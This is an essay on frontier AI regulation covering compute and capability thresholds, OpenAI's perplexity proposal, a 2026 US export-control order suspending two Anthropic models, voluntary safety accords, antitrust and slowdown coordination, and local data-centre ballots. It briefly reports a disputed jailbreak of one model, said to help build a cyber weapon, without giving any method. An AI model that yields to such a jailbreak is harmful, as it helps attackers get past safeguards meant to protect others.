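Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so rules based on computing power can miss some of those models. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem. Leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety policies that define which abilities trigger stronger security and limits on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

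A regulator can't learn anything from a capability test until there is a model to test, and by then somebody may have stolen the weights. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails to break into a network on the first attempt may succeed with better tools and more time, but a developer that wants to stay below the regulatory threshold has no reason to provide them.

The other option is to regulate companies by their revenue or AI spending. This covers everything a company does, including reinforcement learning, inference and models it uses only internally. A spending test would include a start-up that has raised $10 billion and sold nothing, which a revenue test would miss. Both would probably miss a small team that distils a strong model cheaply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that pretraining compute has become a worse proxy as other uses of compute have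 become more important, and that any legal test should be easy to change.

SB 53 combines two of these approaches by applying its strictest duties only to developers that meet both a 10^26 FLOP threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. This spares small companies, but it also misses any dangerous model that either threshold alone would miss. For dangers that haven't appeared yet, it would probably be safer to regulate companies by their spending and then test their models. Compute would still matter, because it makes up most of a frontier developer's spending.

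### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers measure progress by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how capable AI may become and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

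overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code a 37 percent chance and the mathematical model 47 percent. The next window begins at about 50 percent.

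Suppose developers agreed not to train a model to a loss below 0.70 without first showing strong safeguards. A new method that halved the compute needed to reach 0.70 would bring a developer to the limit sooner, but the developer would still have to show those safeguards before going further. This is an advantage over a threshold in FLOP, which the same method would make easier to evade. Developers can also forecast loss fairly well from smaller runs, so they would know in advance that they were approaching the limit.

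Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. On the first point, a limit on loss would have treated GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2 as nearly equal.

Gaming the test would be a problem because developers would want a bad score. A company could leave most code out of pretraining, so that the model predicted code poorly, and teach it to program later. Every model would also have to be tested on the same secret text. If OpenAI gave competitors the private code it used, they could train on it. An independent body could hold the text and run the tests, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models.

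Perplexity would therefore work better as an early warning than as a limit. Other developers and governments can see from a sudden drop in loss that something important has changed, and a company that publishes its figures voluntarily has less reason to distort them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can also control a finished model directly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Greenberg Traurig, it was the first known use of American export controls for this purpose.

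The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that an Amazon researcher had reportedly found in Fable 5. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities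 that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day.

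Whether the order was legal depends on what Anthropic was said to be exporting, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities. The weights are the clearest case, but they never leave the company's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees, not customers. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. The letter went further and covered any use of the models.

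Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating access to Fable as an export is hard to justify. Under the export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and a customer who gets an answer never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department could reply that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

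BIS faced the same problem when Chinese companies rented chips abroad, and solved it by requiring a licence for the chip. With a hosted model, BIS has no such object to license. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

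### Access before release

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a framework for the government to see powerful models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a test of their cyber abilities. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the test is classified, whereas the EU's criteria are public. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The developer also helps officials choose those partners. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days of access, according to Freshfields.

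The framework is voluntary on paper, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created a licensing system by order anyway, because he would need authority from a statute.

In practice, developers know what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Altman said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this as evidence that the framework is voluntary "in name only." The Center is a frequent critic of Trump. OpenAI's statements support the Center's account of events, but they don't show what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

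Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Months before training a model, a developer can calculate whether it will cross a public compute threshold. The developer can't calculate in advance how the model will do on a secret test, although secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass.

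### Whether hosted models are as controllable as chips

In one respect, the June episode suggests that hosted models are easier to control than chips. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours of getting a letter, and customers had no copies to hide or smuggle. The American government can't recall chips that are already in China.

The letter worked because Anthropic had the weights and obeyed. A letter to Moonshot in Beijing would not have worked, nor would a letter recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. Unlike a chip, a model can be controlled only while everyone who holds the weights keeps them secret. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open models have to work through other chokepoints.

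Control over a model also loses its value sooner than control over chips. Customers had already collected answers from Fable 5 that nobody could take back. Open-weight models catch up within months, whereas China will probably need years to replace Nvidia's best chips. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers even in June.

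The order was also much less precise than a control on chips can be. A chip seller has a limited number of large customers and can investigate each one, while Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to its model. The later exemption for listed organisations shows that the government can be more selective, but mainly by choosing who gets access, which excludes most ordinary users.

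Compute gives the government a second way to act if a developer refuses to obey. Sastry and colleagues suggest that officials could ask the company that runs the chips to shut a dangerous system down. Anthropic rents most of its chips from a few large American companies, so officials would know which companies to ask. They would have a much harder time finding someone running a downloaded open-weight model on a dozen chips of their own.

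## Whether concentration strengthens or weakens the regulator

Concentration could make AI easier or harder to regulate. When the American government wanted two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it sent the company one letter. Regulators can work this way because so few companies run the most capable models. But those companies also have a great deal of money and expertise, and government agencies increasingly use their products.

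### Two arguments from the same fact

People who think concentration helps the regulator reason roughly as follows.

1. A few companies train nearly all frontier models, at a few large sites.
2. An industry with fewer companies and sites costs less to inspect.
3. The companies obey when the regulator finds a problem.

People who think it weakens the regulator accept the first of these premises and add three others.

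1. The companies that can afford frontier training have enormous revenue or investment, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology best.
2. They can turn money and expertise into political influence.
3. Governments come to need their products, and so hesitate to punish them.

Both sides assume that AI development is concentrated in a few companies, which is true of frontier training but not of AI as a whole. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so a regulator that watches only them will miss a lot of other activity. Concentration does plausibly make inspection cheaper. If a team of inspectors costs $3 million a year per developer, supervising five developers costs $15 million a year and supervising 500 costs $1.5 billion.

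Concentration makes violations easier to find, but it also makes threats of suspension harder to carry out, so a regulator can be less sure that companies will obey. Suspending one of 50 equal companies removes 2 percent of a market's service, while suspending one of five removes 20 percent. OpenAI used about 29 percent of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025 and serves around a billion people, so few governments would want to shut it down. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by fining companies or issuing orders that cover only one model.

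### Lobbying and its limits

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can use to protect its market power.

A small group of companies can also organise more easily. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $10 billion. If five companies share the cost equally, each saves $2 billion by defeating the rule and has good reason to pay for a campaign. If a thousand companies share it, each saves only $10 million and may leave the campaign to the others.

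AI companies have increased their political spending quickly. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 figure. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws. But in February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. That gift equals less than three hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so these companies could spend far more. They don't all want the same rules, though, so some of their spending offsets the rest.

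AI companies also don't always get what they ask for. In 2026, they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's unfriendly response, which implied that the companies wanted to keep competitors out.

### What governments need from developers

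President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as an AI-powered front door to federal services. A year earlier, the government's chief information officer had told Nextgov that the administration hoped AI could make up for staff losses. An agency that has replaced employees with an AI model can't easily do without AI, although it may be able to switch to another developer's model.

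The US government's dispute with Anthropic tested how easily a government can switch AI suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them up to six months to switch. The long transition suggests that the government depended on Anthropic, but it could consider leaving only because other companies sold similar models.

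Governments also depend on developers for information. In December, the White House said that its AI task force and six companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The assessment may well be correct, but some of those companies had made the discoveries.

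A government that wants its own experts has to compete for them. The top of the main federal pay scale is a little under $200,000 a year, and Anthropic spends more than that on its average employee every two months.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good case for comparing the two arguments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Basu reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding."

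The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

| What each company agreed to | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | December 2026 |
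| Adopt basic company standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors review whether it is keeping its promises | January 2027 |

Concentration made this easier because officials could meet representatives of all six companies together and set common dates nine weeks after the signing. With 500 developers, they would probably have needed a formal rule and a much longer consultation.

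The commitments are weak. They are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient to keep the contract. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm on December 31 and showing it very little. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the compute that developers rent, have not signed.

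Breaking the promises could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about safety might count as deception. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, so he helps run a voluntary programme with companies that his agency is investigating. This could make him too lenient with them or give him a great deal of informal power over them.

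Capture is too simple an explanation for the Accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, so the administration may have wanted light rules without any lobbying. Anthropic, one of the signatories, wanted more, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start". The text mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Better evidence will come in 2027, when it should be clearer whether the auditors can examine unreleased models, whether they can publish what they find, and what happens to a company that fails.

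### Competition and joint restraint

Antitrust authorities generally want more competitors. Having more AI developers would make a government less dependent on any one of them, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests. But a safety regulator would have more companies to inspect, and each might have less profit to spend on precautions and more reason to hurry.

The two policies conflict mainly over developers and cloud companies. Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated steps in the supply chain, such as lithography and mineral refining, because foreign companies or states control them.

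The conflict is sharpest when developers want to slow down together. Suppose each month of lead is worth $100 million to a developer. If it pauses alone for three months to fix a safety problem, it loses $300 million to its rivals. If they all pause, nobody falls behind. Safety-minded companies therefore have a good reason to coordinate, but cartels work the same way, since companies that agree not to improve their products can save money without losing customers.

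On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic and the other three companies, arguing that an agreement to slow progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

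According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort.

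The subscribers who are suing will have to show that an agreement exists. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. A company can praise a competitor's essay without promising to delay a model. Sam Altman said that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption, but he was referring to giving the public confidence in safety and did not specify a pace.

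*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines the antitrust risk of a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, under which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, other developers then pause related work, and they all resume once they have adequate safeguards. According to the paper, there is little antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. A contract that obliges them all to pause is riskier, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output.

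Opinions differ on whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether ordinary antitrust principles can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

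Regulators can probably tell safety cooperation from collusion in easy cases. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour leaves every company free to compete, whereas agreeing on release dates doesn't. An agreement not to train beyond a certain capability is much harder to classify, because the safety measure is itself a restriction on output. It would be safer for a public authority to set such a limit, after hearing from customers and smaller developers as well as the companies that want it.

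### Supervising a few, serving many

One way to reconcile the two policies is to put the strictest safety duties on the largest developers and require them to offer their services widely. Hospitals, start-ups and universities could then build on the best models without training their own, and regulators would still have only a few companies to inspect. Sastry and colleagues warn that with centralised AI projects, society may lose the creativity of the market unless many people can build on the resulting systems.

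Wider access to AI models spreads the benefits of AI more than the power over it. A start-up that builds on Claude, for example, still depends on Anthropic's prices and rules. Wider access also gives distillers, who train their own models on another model's answers, more opportunities to collect those answers. A developer would therefore need some freedom to refuse suspicious customers, but it could abuse that freedom to refuse competitors.

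Governments can reduce their dependence on AI developers by buying from several of them, keeping data in formats that any model can use, and paying for independent expertise. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $17 million, enough for a substantial team of inspectors. Funding the regulator this way would make its budget grow with the industry, but might also make it reluctant to restrain that growth.

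### When the state has too much control

A government strong enough to control the largest developers may also be strong enough to abuse them. Sastry and colleagues warn that records of computing can reveal private activities and trade secrets, and that companies could use state power against their competitors. They add that centralised power has often been used to suppress dissent.

Events in 2026 resembled two of these dangers. The Defense Department's demand concerned domestic surveillance, and the company that refused it lost government business. When the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 in June, officials let selected organisations use the model first. There is no public evidence that they favoured their friends, but a government with that power could.

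Rules can also entrench large companies even when the regulator doesn't favour them. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, that is about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales.

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards.

- Governments should leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone.
- They should collect as little private information as possible.
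- They should reserve controls on compute for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.
- They should review the controls at least once a year.
- Legislators should write limits and procedures into the law, including public consultation, protection for whistle-blowers, independent inspectors, review by courts and published reports.

Excluding ordinary chips would protect nearly everyone. The paper estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centres. To protect privacy, it suggests technology that could let a regulator check whether a computation complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it. Nobody has yet shown that this works securely at the necessary scale.

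A fixed threshold would protect small users less over time. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, far beyond the means of any individual or university laboratory. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, the same run will cost about $7 million after ten years. Officials could raise the threshold in an annual review, but they may not want to give up powers they already have.

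Critics object to the central control itself. Sastry and colleagues cite Adam Thierer, who stresses the economic cost of requiring permission to compute, and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai. Howard argued in 2023 that strict licensing would leave the most powerful models with governments and a few companies, and that this could be more dangerous than letting many people have them. The safeguards don't resolve his objection, because they limit how officials use their control but don't remove it.

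They also work only if governments follow them. The June letter to Anthropic took effect without public consultation, and the government's test for deciding which models to examine before release is secret. Courts offer some protection. After Anthropic sued over the February order, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked it in March. But a company that depends on the government for licences and contracts may prefer to settle quietly.

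### Voters near the data centres

Local voters also have some power over AI developers, because a data centre needs land, electricity and usually the consent of a local authority. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten American states voted on 41 measures about data centres, and the industry lost all but one, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

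Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the other measures were only advisory. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, were the exception and rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

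Limiting each site to 25 megawatts prevents giant sites but still allows large training runs. The limit is strict by the industry's standards, since the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would fill 76 such sites. But 25 megawatts of Nvidia's GB200s can do the work of about 30,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

Voters who opposed data centres were mostly not trying to regulate AI models. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers have fought for years. A developer could satisfy many of these voters by paying for new power lines and quieter cooling without making its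 models any safer.

Developers can often avoid local restrictions by building elsewhere. Most American towns didn't vote on data centres, and some want the tax revenue. Training can also take place far from customers. Sastry and colleagues call moving to avoid regulation "regulatory flight", and note that customers may likewise prefer cloud companies that monitor them less.

Moving takes time, however, and delays do more harm when chips are scarce. A developer that loses a site may have to go to the back of the queue for a grid connection. Building abroad can be just as slow, and it gives another government control over the site. Local opposition would matter much more if it spread to whole states. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

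Bans on construction leave existing data centres running, and Ohio has more than 200. If enough communities stop new ones while demand keeps growing, the owners of existing sites can charge more for their computing power, and newcomers will find it harder to compete.
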